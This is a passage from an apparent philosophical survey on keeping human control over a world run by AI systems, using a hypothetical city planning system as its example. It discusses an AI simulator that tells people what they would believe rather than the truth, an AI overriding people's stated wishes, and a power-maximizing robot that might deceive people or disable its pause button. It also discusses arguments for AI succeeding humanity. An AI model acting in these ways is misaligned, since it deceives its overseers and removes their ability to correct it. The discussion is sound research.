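Only the last case tells them apart, and people can't use it in training because they would mark the wrong answer as correct. If they included it by accident, they would reward the simulator, which copies their mistakes.

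The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's. When ARC offered prizes for solutions, it could still describe how each training method it had thought of might fail, with the system giving plainly bad answers despite having the information to give better ones. So no method was guaranteed to work, though ARC said such cases might or might not come up in practice. Researchers introducing a later project, EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, wrote that they still had no surefire way to recover information that a system has and people don't.

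Even a complete solution would have limits, because Christiano and colleagues aim only for honest answers to clear questions that people already understand. The council could find out whether everyone at the harbour can still reach the hospital in half an hour, or whether satisfaction with transport rose because the unhappy people had moved away. But it couldn't find out whether closing the line was good for the city over fifty years if the answer depended on ideas nobody there had yet. They compare this to an AI answering people who think bad air causes flu, which would not have to teach them about viruses.

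### Acting on what people would want

If people can't judge the long run for themselves, an AI system might act on what they would want if they could. Writers on AI call this *indirect normativity*, because people specify how to work out the goal instead of the goal itself. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his "volition", which is to have the diamond.

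Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should do something similar for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agreed. He didn't mean a simple majority, since a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent. In the city, people who depend on the harbour line might prevail over many more who would slightly prefer cheaper tickets.

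Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain such a wish to the person who supposedly has it. The distance is short if she would agree as soon as someone told her, medium if it would take long education and argument, and long if she would find the wish incomprehensible. He would use distant wishes much more readily to prevent actions than to require them. If people's unimaginably distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of treasuring cheesecake, for reasons no one today could grasp, that would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the world's cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. By the same rule, a planning system could refuse to sell off the land under the tram tracks, but it couldn't knock down a district for a purpose it couldn't explain.

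Christiano and colleagues sketch a more gradual version, which relies on honest answers from the AI. A person says which version of herself, a day from now, she would trust to make decisions for her, after asking the AI questions such as whether that version has eaten and is safe. She doesn't have to judge the distant future. That later self picks another in the same way, and the process continues until one of them understands enough to judge what the AI has been doing. Small errors at each step could make the process go wrong, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people run the same risk without AI, since their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. Because the AI has to act now, it must predict what most of these later selves would say.

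### Someone who can answer for it

Honest reports and accurate predictions of people's wishes don't establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, took up this problem from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Many governments and campaigners wanted such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what that meant. One fear was a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

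Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that it isn't enough to have a person "in the loop", because she may only press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Even someone whose choices make a real difference may lack meaningful control if she can't appreciate what the system is able to do. But they don't think that delegating a decision to a machine automatically ends human responsibility. They set two conditions for keeping it:

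- *Tracking:* the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing:* it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation. If that person is to answer for it fairly, she must also have understood enough about the system.

The city's planning system would meet the tracking condition if its plans changed when the reasons did. If it learned that kidney patients took the harbour tram to dialysis, it would keep the line open or find them another way to get there. A system that only raised a satisfaction score would fail, even if it happened to keep the line open.

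Tracing doesn't require anyone to follow several thousand pages about the closure. The head of transport might know that the system forecasts housing demand well but makes mistakes about small neighbourhoods, and might still have let it close lines without a public hearing. She could answer for that decision. If nobody in the city knows even that much, the system fails the condition, however good its plans are.

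A system could meet both the tracing and tracking conditions for meaningful human control in a city whose residents have hardly any say. Tracing requires only one informed official, and the reasons the system must respond to under tracking may be hers. Meaningful human control gives the residents someone to blame, but to steer, they would also have to be able to replace her.

### Choosing an adviser

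The singer can choose a surgeon sensibly because other people have already done much of the judging. The surgeon's teachers examined him, and his colleagues would notice if his patients kept dying. Someone who needs advice on a subject no human understands has no such people to rely on. If she can't judge the advice, it is hard to see how she could judge the adviser.

Defenders of delegation can reply that people often judge advisers by their records. The city could test each system on questions whose answers people know, set rival systems to find faults in one another's plans, and keep the ones that do best. Experiments could partly settle how far people can rely on such checks. But in the vault example, a direct translator and a human simulator would have identical records on every question whose answer people knew, so those records could not show which was which. Competition for customers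 might favour the simulator, because it never says anything customers would find hard to believe. To choose well, someone would need to know how training had shaped the system, or be able to look inside it and see which of the two it was.

### Advisers who change what people want

An AI adviser that people consult every day will also affect what they want. Christiano told Filan that this scared him. A society that gradually comes to want the wrong things will be happy with them, and nobody outside it can say that it should try again.

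Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest a way to detect deliberate manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advert that leads her, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. She would never notice anything wrong. But if she had watched almost any other advert that seemed just as acceptable beforehand, she would think making paperclips a poor use of her time. An AI system that compared these possible lives could treat the paperclip life as suspect, even if nobody understood how the advert worked. Christiano and colleagues also want each possible future to be judged by someone who doesn't live in it, so that a system gains nothing by making the people in that future easy to please.

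They recognise that the comparison can mislead. If most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, staying sane would be the unusual result, so they would also favour conditions like those humans are adapted to. Someone who gives up a cruel opinion after one unlikely conversation would also look manipulated compared with her other possible selves. The method also depends on manipulation being rare. If people consult AI advisers every day in all of their possible lives, the advisers will have shaped the average life too.

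### What people would want and what they decide

Suppose the planning system correctly predicts that, after a year of hearings, the residents would vote to close the harbour line, so it closes the line without hearings or a vote. The residents get the outcome they would have chosen, but anyone who values self-government for its own sake will think they have lost something because they didn't choose it themselves.

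Yudkowsky accepted part of this objection. He thought that people who help a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard their argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But he thought powerful AI was different. A genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish, then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, wouldn't be helping him. So Yudkowsky's AI could sometimes overrule people's stated wishes based on what they would say.

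In the discussion of strategy-stealing, Christiano said that if a system understood people well and still decided not to defer to them, it should be right on average. The commenter riceissa found this confusing, since people would probably disagree with their more reflective selves about many things and so would likely be unhappy with a system that followed those selves. Christiano replied that he would rather have an AI that satisfied his "actual preferences" than any other kind. But the complaint is about who decides, so it would remain even if such a system were right on average and its results were good.

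A better reply is that AI systems could use the predictions to keep choices open until people make them. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to leave options open where humanity's future depended on decisions people had not yet made. Christiano and colleagues would accept a future in which AI systems look after the basics and mostly wait for people to work out what is good. In the city, the planning system could stop running the trams but leave the tracks in place until the residents had voted. This would work for many large, slow questions, but not for a run on the banks that the systems had to stop overnight.

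### What people would still have to understand

The residents could delegate in this way without knowing how the grid balances its load or why a particular line closed. They would need to know their own aims well enough to recognise a result they didn't want. The singer can do that as soon as she sings, but people may argue for years about whether a city has become a decent place to live. The residents would also need to understand the questions they put to the system and think of the right ones, because a council that asks only whether satisfaction has gone up won't learn about the people who left.

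A few people would need to understand what the systems can do, where they tend to go wrong, and whether they report what they know or only what people would believe. The other residents would need good grounds for trusting these few, and a way to replace them. If someone at the city's university could show that the planning system answers honestly, nobody would have to read the several thousand pages about the tram line. A resident could ask it whether the closure had cut anyone off from the hospital, and have reason to believe the answer.

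## The view that giving up control can be acceptable

If the resident asks the planning system whether the closure cut anyone off from the hospital, and nobody can tell whether its answer is honest, the residents have lost the control that people who hold the fourth view hoped to save. People who hold the fifth view can accept this and still say it doesn't show that the city is a bad place to live.

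### Control over oneself and over others

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom. People admire self-control for more than its usefulness. Kant counted it as part of a person's inner worth, and judges reward gymnasts for control over their own bodies. But it is usually wrong for one adult to want full control over another, and slavery is the extreme case.

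Nyholm applies both thoughts to AI. If a hospital uses an AI system to pursue its own goals, the system may be an extension of the hospital's agency, and controlling it is then a kind of self-control. If an AI system were a person, though, complete control over it would be more like owning a slave. Nyholm's "control dilemma" is that keeping control of such a system might be wrong and losing control might be dangerous.

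He doubts that robots will ever have the kind of mind that would make them persons. He worries more about what controlling a lifelike robot would symbolise. The robot Erica looks like a woman, so a wish to control it completely would represent a wish to control a human being, even if Erica feels nothing. He mostly advises against building such robots without a strong reason.

The city's planning system has no face, so on Nyholm's reasoning it seems to be an extension of the city's own agency, which the city should keep under control. He also treats understanding a thing as part of controlling it, and cites Martha Nussbaum's view that control over one's environment, including the right to take part in politics, is good as an end. Nyholm therefore supports the fifth view less than he seems to, because he shows that control isn't always good but gives the residents no reason to stop governing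 themselves.

Chin and colleagues describe a reply by Vacek (2023), who suggests that people should want limited yet considerable control over AI systems. This seems sensible, because people who had to settle every step themselves might as well do the work without AI. Considerable control over other people is also often acceptable. A head chef decides what her cooks prepare and stops them serving bad fish, but she shouldn't choose their friends. The council could likewise limit what the planning system may do without claiming to own it. But the residents can't tell when the system has crossed those limits, so the limits wouldn't help them.

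### If AI systems were persons

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match theirs. He argues that, in general, people should not design AI persons to be safe or aligned, because a person with proper self-respect will sometimes put her own interests first, and others can't rely on her always to share their goals.

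Pruss (2026) objects to making digital persons at all. People make artefacts to serve their purposes, so whoever designs one imposes a purpose on somebody else's life. He thinks this is wrong even if the purpose is for the AI to live freely.

These arguments give people a reason not to build AI persons, and perhaps to free any that exist, but not much reason to let them run a city. Someone who frees a slave gives up control over him, but doesn't have to put him in charge of the household. If the planning system turned out to be a person, the residents might have to let it stop planning, but they wouldn't have to give it the final decision on tram lines.

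The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has proposed a middle course between owning AI systems and surrendering control to them. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he suggested in 2023 that people might treat some AI systems more like citizens than tools, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving vehicles. He pointed out that people with different goals already live together. Citizens share power, so people would not necessarily lose their say under this arrangement. But an AI citizen that could copy itself a million times before an election might soon be able to outvote them.

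### If only well-being matters

*Welfarism* is the view that only well-being matters in itself. Welfarists value control only for its effect on people's lives, so they think an incomprehensible world is bad only if it makes lives worse. If the residents live better under the planning system than their grandparents did under the council, a welfarist will count the change as an improvement.

Welfarists can accept nearly all of the first view's claims about mistakes, since a hidden mistake can ruin lives. How much of the second view they accept depends on what they think well-being is. If it is pleasure, lack of control does not in itself make a pleasant life worse. If it is getting what one wants, control adds to the well-being of people who want it. If directing one's own life is part of living well, welfarists will object to the city for much the same reasons as people who hold the second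 view.

Suppose people in two cities have equally pleasant lives, but only those in one city understand and govern it. A welfarist who thinks well-being is pleasure has no reason to prefer either city. But if she thinks there is even a small chance that self-government matters in itself, she should choose the city that people govern, because it is better if self-government does matter and no worse if it doesn't.

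The welfarist case holds only if the incomprehensible city improves people's lives enough to outweigh the chance that welfarism is false. It could well do so. If AI systems prevented most cancers by methods no doctor could follow, few people would refuse the treatment to keep medicine comprehensible. The trade is harder to justify when the gain is a slightly shorter journey to work, or when residents can't reverse the choice if they change their minds about what matters.

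Carers must also be able to recognise well-being. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who have come to serve ants, using abilities far beyond the ants' own. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do or whether they need to do anything. They go on helping the remaining ants while the colonies collapse, and they aren't especially troubled, because they are still doing their tasks well. Similarly, good service in ordinary times is weak evidence that AI systems would know what to do when people's lives started to go wrong in some new way. The story doesn't refute welfarism, since a welfarist would agree that the humans failed the ants.

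Even reliable care might leave people with nothing worth doing. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* grants that people who could always get whatever they wanted might be happy but have meaningless lives. It also grants that overcoming self-imposed limits may add less to a life than overcoming limits the world sets. But Shiller thinks it very unlikely that human lives now contain just the right amount of difficulty. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that financial stability will mean more to them later.

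Some activities survive when nobody needs them. People still climb mountains they could reach by helicopter, and play chess although computers play it better. A nurse who loves her job because her patients need her would lose more if they no longer did, but a welfarist can weigh her loss against the patients' better health, which is a reasonable trade if she finds something else to care about.

### Letting AI systems inherit the future

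Shiller himself uses well-being to defend the much more drastic conclusion that people should let humanity die out so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources.

He assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant trait, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love, and that leaving out cruelty and other human vices will be fairly easy. His argument starts from a duty most people accept, which is not to seek a small benefit now that does far greater harm to future generations, for instance by heating the planet. This duty holds even though policies affect who is born, so the people who suffer from a policy may exist only because of it.

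Shiller thinks the duty must be about how well off future people are overall, since no particular person would have been better off under another policy. He sees no good reason why such a duty should forbid making the future worse but never require making it much better. So if people could have artificial children who would live far better lives than humans and need fewer resources, people would have a strong moral reason to have them.

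Shiller doesn't want anyone to kill themselves or to force the proposal on others, and he leaves room for a right to have natural children. Humanity could shrink over several generations, and small human communities could remain for the sake of diversity. He recognises that some readers will take his conclusion as evidence that one of the assumptions is false.

Shiller's argument depends on replacement doing comparatively little harm to people. Many would consider the end of humanity an enormous loss, however comfortable the last generation was. Shiller replies that attachment to one's own species is like the biases people have towards their own sex or race. This comparison is hasty, because someone can want her family to continue without thinking less of her neighbours' children, and she would still have reason to object if those children were to replace her own.

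*Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar complaint with a story about chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The paper expresses a preference for a future for humanity's actual descendants, even if it contained less total well-being.

Sutton reaches a conclusion close to Shiller's with a different argument. In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI systems or augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

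Sutton predicts that AI will succeed humans, which could be true without being good. But he also gives reasons to welcome it. He considers designed intelligence one of the great stages of the universe, after the stars, the planets and life, and thinks people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them. He told a reporter, in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

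Sutton accepts a central claim of the deflationary view, that most people have little influence on what happens even now. He thinks people should still work towards goals for their own lives and families, which are much easier to control than the universe, but he finds it rather aggressive to insist that the whole future go one's own way. He also says that succession could turn out badly and that any change should be voluntary.

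Patel agreed with Sutton's prediction but didn't share his comfort with it. He argued that calling AI systems our offspring doesn't make it safe to give them power, since people would rightly worry if the next human generation were going to be Nazis. Parents shouldn't plan their children's careers, but they do try to bring up honest children who would refuse to do harm, and Patel thought people could aim for something similar with AI. When Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

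Some successionists would give up even that much influence. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium in New York whose participants think that AI systems could become our moral superiors and that aligning them with human values is wrong. Even if superior beings deserved the future, people would need a way to tell that a particular system was morally superior, and not just more powerful and persuasive.

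*Should The Future Be Human?* sets more cautious conditions for accepting successors, including that they be conscious and clearly separate individuals. The consciousness condition matters most for Shiller's argument. If the successors felt nothing, they could build cities and make music, but nobody would enjoy them. People might have to decide whether to accept successors before knowing how to test them for consciousness, and they couldn't correct a mistake once humanity was gone. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that people who think like Sutton are playing dice with humanity's future. Conklin (2023) argues that we have a duty not to create AI beings whose interests would exceed ours in quality or quantity, because of the risk to both humanity's survival and their own.

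Consent is a further difficulty. If no organisation speaks for humanity, as Sutton says, then none can agree to a handover on its behalf. A council might vote to let AI systems inherit one city, but that would also affect people outside it. Shiller's gradual decline has a similar problem. Even if every couple who had an artificial child chose freely, the few people who wanted a human society for their own children would eventually have too few human neighbours to form one.

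### Enhancing people

People might instead enhance themselves, through genetic changes or devices connected to the brain, until they could understand the world again. This proposal shares the first two views' premise that understanding is worth keeping, and its conclusion is that people should change themselves to keep it.

In the city, a few enhanced councillors might read the several thousand pages about the tram line over a weekend. Some humans would then understand the city, but most residents would notice little difference at first. Unless residents could remove the councillors from office, they would still be living under a kindly master, who would now be human.

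Enhancement might also come too late. Shiller points out that human bodies weren't designed to be easy to repair, and that genes and environment affect people in complicated ways. He thinks it will most likely be easier to build new minds without our faults than to fix ours. A child born with better genes would still take about twenty years to grow up, and in that time developers could replace the city's AI systems many times. Devices might enhance people sooner, but if an AI system inside the device did most of the thinking, it could be hard to tell whether the councillor understood the tram plan or merely felt that she did.

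A more serious objection is that enhanced people may not want what people want now. Someone who could follow the whole economy at a glance might find ordinary family life dull, or decide that the harbour district wasn't worth saving. Sutton expects children to keep developing values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents, as they always have. Patel's worry about future generations also applies, since being human doesn't guarantee that someone will use new powers well.

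*Why I am not a successionist* accepts very gradual improvement if each generation endorses the next and nobody is replaced at any particular moment. These conditions are a good safeguard against sudden changes but a limited one against slow ones, because every generation could approve of its children even if the first would have been appalled by the tenth. The same is true of ordinary history, and many people are glad that their great-grandparents didn't get to decide what they would value. But those great-grandparents could argue with their children in terms both understood. If enhancement changed people enough in one generation, parents might be unable to follow their children's reasoning.

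## Does steering a system require understanding it?

People would have less reason to enhance themselves if they could steer the world without understanding it. The driver who can't explain her engine suggests that this is sometimes possible, but Wiener's bottle-maker went bankrupt before he understood what his machine was doing. Cybernetics, the study of control in animals, machines and societies, has some exact results about what a controller needs, though people often take them to prove more than they do.

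### Having enough responses

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treats control as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, the controller chooses a column in response, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. His *law of requisite variety* holds if no outcome appears twice in the same column, meaning that a controller who always made the same response would get a different outcome from every disturbance. Under that condition, the number of different outcomes can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

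Suppose that when the harbour tram still had a driver, eight kinds of trouble could delay it. The driver could either wait or switch to a side track. The table shows how many minutes late the tram arrived.

| Trouble | Wait | Switch track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 |

If the driver waited in the odd-numbered cases and switched in the even-numbered ones, the tram would be 0, 2, 4 or 6 minutes late. Each delay appears only once in each column, so at most two of the eight kinds of trouble can end in the same delay, and she could not reduce the number of different delays below four. To arrive on time whatever happened, she would need at least eight responses.

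Engineers count such quantities in *bits*, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Eight disturbances are 3 bits and two responses are 1 bit, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. The driver can't get below four outcomes through skill or effort, because the limit follows from the table.

Controlling a real situation often takes fewer responses than the condition implies. A house with thick walls stays at much the same temperature in many kinds of weather, even if nobody touches the heating. Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If every delay appeared twice in each column, two responses might bring the eight kinds of trouble down to two outcomes. Troubles also tend to come in patterns. If ice on the rails always brings a power cut, the driver has fewer separate problems than she first thought. Ashby considered finding such patterns the only hope for a controller who can't get more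 responses or accept worse results. Finding a pattern is a kind of understanding, so someone who understands more can often manage with fewer responses.

The law therefore doesn't prove that a sufficiently complex world would be beyond human control. Proving it would require counting that world's separate disturbances, and nobody knows how to do that even for a city.

### Leaving the disturbances to an assistant

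The law limits whoever deals with the disturbances, and someone else can choose the goal. Suppose the tram gets a control system that can produce any possible delay, whichever kind of trouble occurs, by choosing one of eight responses. A resident can ask only for the tram to be on time, or for it to be two minutes late so that people from the ferry can catch it. She gets what she asks for, even though she has only one bit of choice and couldn't name any of the eight kinds of trouble.

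Ashby proved that if a perfect regulator stands between a person and the disturbances and takes its target from her, she has complete control over the outcome. The proof assumes that the regulator is perfect and obedient, and to check either, she has to be able to tell whether she got what she asked for. A resident can check with a watch whether a tram arrived when she asked. But if she asked for a tram service that would be good for the harbour over fifty years, a system that ignored her might look just like one that obeyed.

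Ashby saw that people could regulate much more by using machines. Twenty men may be unable to keep two thousand rooms at the right temperature and humidity by working the controls themselves, but they may manage it as mechanics looking after air-conditioning machines. In another example, a water bath needs a hundred corrections a day for a year, each a choice between warmer and cooler, or 36,500 bits in total. If someone can design a thermostat with about 1,000 bits' worth of decisions, she gets about 36 times as much regulation as she put in. He compared this to a crane driver, who can lift a locomotive by moving a lever because coal or oil supplies the rest of the power.

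In a 1956 book, Ashby wondered whether people might build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. This is close to the view that people can use AI systems they don't understand to steer the world. However, he assumed throughout the book that someone had already settled which outcomes were acceptable. His result shows how a person with few options can bring about an outcome she has chosen and can recognise, but it doesn't help her choose it.

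Chin and colleagues distinguish the responses a system could make from those it will make. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but it won't keep a building warm in one if somebody has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, the council may have the legal right to replace the planning system, but if no councillor would ever dare to use that right, it doesn't add to the responses the city will make.

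### Must a good controller be a model?

Another famous result seems to show directly that control requires understanding. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that controlling anything well requires building a model of it. In one of their examples, an airport's control tower is the regulator, the system includes the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel, and the disturbances include snow and mechanical emergencies.

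They measured success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which is lower the more predictable the outcomes are. Their theorem says that the simplest of the best possible regulators always does the same thing when the system is in the same state. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that, in one state of the system, the regulator sometimes does one thing and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
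2. It could make the outcomes more predictable by favouring the action whose outcome is already the more common one overall.
3. So it wasn't one of the best possible regulators. In the best ones, all the actions used in any one state lead to the same outcome.
4. If several such actions remain, the regulator can drop all but one without doing any worse.

In the theorem, "model" means only a rule that pairs each state of the system with one action. Conant and Ashby acknowledged some of the theorem's limits. Other, needlessly complicated regulators might work equally well, and these need not be models. If the way the system behaves changes over time, the regulator's rule has to change too.

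Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematical paper. He pointed out that a device that only copied its input to its output could count as a model of something very complex. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, though providing that knowledge is much of what a model is for. A regulator that passes the test behaves as if it had worked out the system's state and then acted on it, but it need not do so internally.

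Many regulators seem to work without understanding the system they steer. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem concerns how an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at such a task. That keeps something of the original idea, but an observer's interpretation is very different from understanding by whoever is in control.

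Wentworth then looked for conditions under which a regulator really would have to carry a model inside it. He found four:

- The regulator has to make the best possible decisions with the information it gets.
- The information arrives in stages, so the regulator must keep some of it until it decides.
- Keeping information is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- What arrives later can pose many different problems. More exactly, whenever two early pieces of evidence would justify different beliefs about the system, at least one of the later problems calls for different decisions.

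Under these conditions, the minimum information the regulator must keep is the probability of each state of the system, given the early evidence. These probabilities are a model of the system in the ordinary sense.

A nurse leaving a note for the next shift is in a similar position. If the only decision left is whether to give the patient a certain pill at noon, she can write "yes" or "no". If the next nurse might have to make any decision about the patient, the note has to describe his probable condition. Rules of thumb work well for the driver because drivers face much the same few problems every day. A council that has to deal with whatever comes up over thirty years is more like the nurse who might have to make any decision.

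However, the repaired theorem is about the best possible decisions, and a rough idea of how things stand may be enough for tolerable ones. It also requires the regulator to have the model, so if the planning system deals with the disturbances and the council only sets the target, the planning system needs the model. Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it is trying to affect. That is sensible advice for most decision-makers, but the original theorem doesn't prove it, and neither theorem shows that residents need to understand a city that something else regulates.

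### Changing the world without steering it

Someone can have a large effect on the world and no control over it at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that separates the two. An agent's *empowerment* is the most information, in bits, that its actions can carry into the situation it will be in later. In symbols, it is the largest possible value of

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

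where A is the action, S is the later state, H(S) is the uncertainty about that state beforehand, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The agent gets the largest value by choosing its actions in whatever proportions carry the most information.

Suppose a woman has a panel with four buttons. One turns on the heating, one opens the front door, one calls a lift and one rings a bell. She presses one button at a time, and in the table she is assumed to use all four equally often.

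| Wiring | Uncertainty before she chooses | Uncertainty after she chooses | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button always has its own result | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| The buttons form two pairs, and chance may swap the results within each pair before every press | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Someone reshuffles all four wires, unseen, before every press | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

In the last row, the door opens or the heating comes on every time she presses a button, and it wouldn't have happened without her. But the result doesn't depend on which button she chose, so she isn't steering. The city's residents may be in the same position when they vote. If a different vote would have produced different policies, but with no connection between what people voted for and what they got, voters would have changed a great deal without steering any of it.

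If the woman could see the wiring before each press, she would get her 2 bits back. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) say that empowerment reflects both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment suited to a person working beside a robot, in which each of her actions can depend on everything she has seen so far.

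The measure counts what her actions could achieve if she used them perfectly, whether or not she knows how. If the wiring never changes but the buttons have no labels, she still scores 2 bits before she has touched the panel. This weakness is a small problem with a fixed panel, because she can learn the wiring. If she knows the four possible results, she can work out three buttons by pressing them and get the fourth by elimination, which gives her full control of the panel.

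She can learn by trying because the wiring is fixed. Like the driver, she knows what each control does but can't explain why, and that is enough as long as nobody changes the wiring.

Empowerment also counts all results equally. Four buttons that each turned a lamp a different colour would also give her 2 bits, so a city could score highly even if its residents could decide nothing they cared about.

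### Making people's power a goal for AI

Some researchers want to give AI systems the task of increasing people's power. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed a measure of this power that takes account of what people know. Their robot considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates how likely she would be to reach each one if she tried. It doesn't try to guess what she wants.

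To calculate her power in bits, the robot raises each of these probabilities to an exponent greater than one (2 in the experiment), adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1² + 1² = 2, which is 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, scores 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is 0 bits. The second person can reach more outcomes but scores lower because she can't rely on getting any of them.

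The person's knowledge matters in several ways. The robot assumes that she will act cautiously and expect the worst of anything the robot has not ruled out in advance. It can therefore increase her power by labelling its buttons and committing to what each one does. If she is likely to press the wrong one, the robot has a reason to check with her first. In a simple case where people make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, it asks twice before obeying.

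The robot also avoids offering too many choices. Suppose someone choosing from six options gets the one she wants about 60 per cent of the time. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, six is about the best number for her and gives her roughly 1.1 bits of power. With twenty options, she would get the one she wanted only 28 per cent of the time, and her power would fall to about 0.65 bits. Klyubin's measure would give the longer menu a higher score. Heitzig and Potham's formula seems to better describe the position of a council that receives several thousand pages of alternatives.

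Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from her goal. The robot didn't know which square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way. This shows that the method can produce helpful behaviour without guessing what someone wants, but only in a world simple enough to list every place she might want to go. They say it still needs testing in large, safety-critical settings with real people.

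They also acknowledge that such a robot might do things people wouldn't like. If it does research and shares its findings, some may make sense only to the robot, so its power would grow faster than anyone else's. It might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would leave them less able to reach their goals. It would often disable a button that could destroy it, since people would lose its help for good. It might disable the pause button too if it thought itself useful enough.

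These problems arise because the robot increases people's power as the robot estimates it, using its own picture of what they know and how well they reason. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could make that picture conveniently wrong. Residents would then be relying on a system they couldn't check, as in Mitelut and colleagues' proposal. A measure of this kind could help people build systems whose controls stay clear and reliable, but somebody would still need to check whether they are.

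It also matters whose power the system increases. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which an assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the space. In one set-up, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appears. The assistant learns to leave the trap in place because removing it would not help the user. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal left the bystander worse off than one that tried to increase the user's empowerment, because the latter had some reason to open up that corner.

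A planning system that served the city's average resident might treat the harbour the same way. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power partly guards against this, because it makes the loss of one person's last either-or choice outweigh any gain to another person who already has at least one such choice.

### When people can do without understanding

When someone puts a cold flask in a laboratory water bath, the thermostat reacts only once the water starts to cool. Ashby called this regulation by error and showed that it can never be perfect, because a thermostat that kept the water at exactly the same temperature would have nothing to react to. The method still works because a slightly cool bath does no harm, and reacting to the small error prevents a large one.

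People control many things in this way while knowing very little about them, but they need to see the effect of each action in time to adjust the next. Suppose a hotel guest wants her shower at 38 degrees, and the water is at 30. Each notch on the tap adds 4 degrees, and she turns it one notch every ten seconds while the water feels too cold. If the water responds at once, she turns the tap twice and stops. If it takes forty seconds to respond, she has turned it four times before she feels any change. The water is then at 34, so she turns it again. Ten seconds later it reaches 38 and she stops, but the last three notches have not taken effect yet, and the water rises to 50, which is hot enough to scald her.

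She could avoid this without learning anything about boilers. If she knew roughly how long the delay was, she could turn the tap twice and wait. A little understanding of the right kind can make up for slow feedback.

The city's residents have a harder version of the problem. They vote every four years, but closing the tram line may not prevent a housing shortage until ten years later, if at all. At each election they are judging results that come partly from decisions made two or three elections ago and partly from everything that has happened since. Knowing about the delay helps them less than it helps the guest, because they don't know how long each decision takes to have an effect or which decision led to which result.

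People also need the system to change slowly enough for them to learn it. Conant and Ashby's theorem allows for slow change, provided the regulator keeps up. If developers replace AI systems every few months, residents might not have time to learn what to expect of them. But people mostly learn how the controls behave, and those can stay the same while everything behind them changes. Someone who learned to drive in a petrol car can drive an electric one because its makers kept the pedals. Developers could also keep the city's controls the same if they wanted to, or if the law required it.

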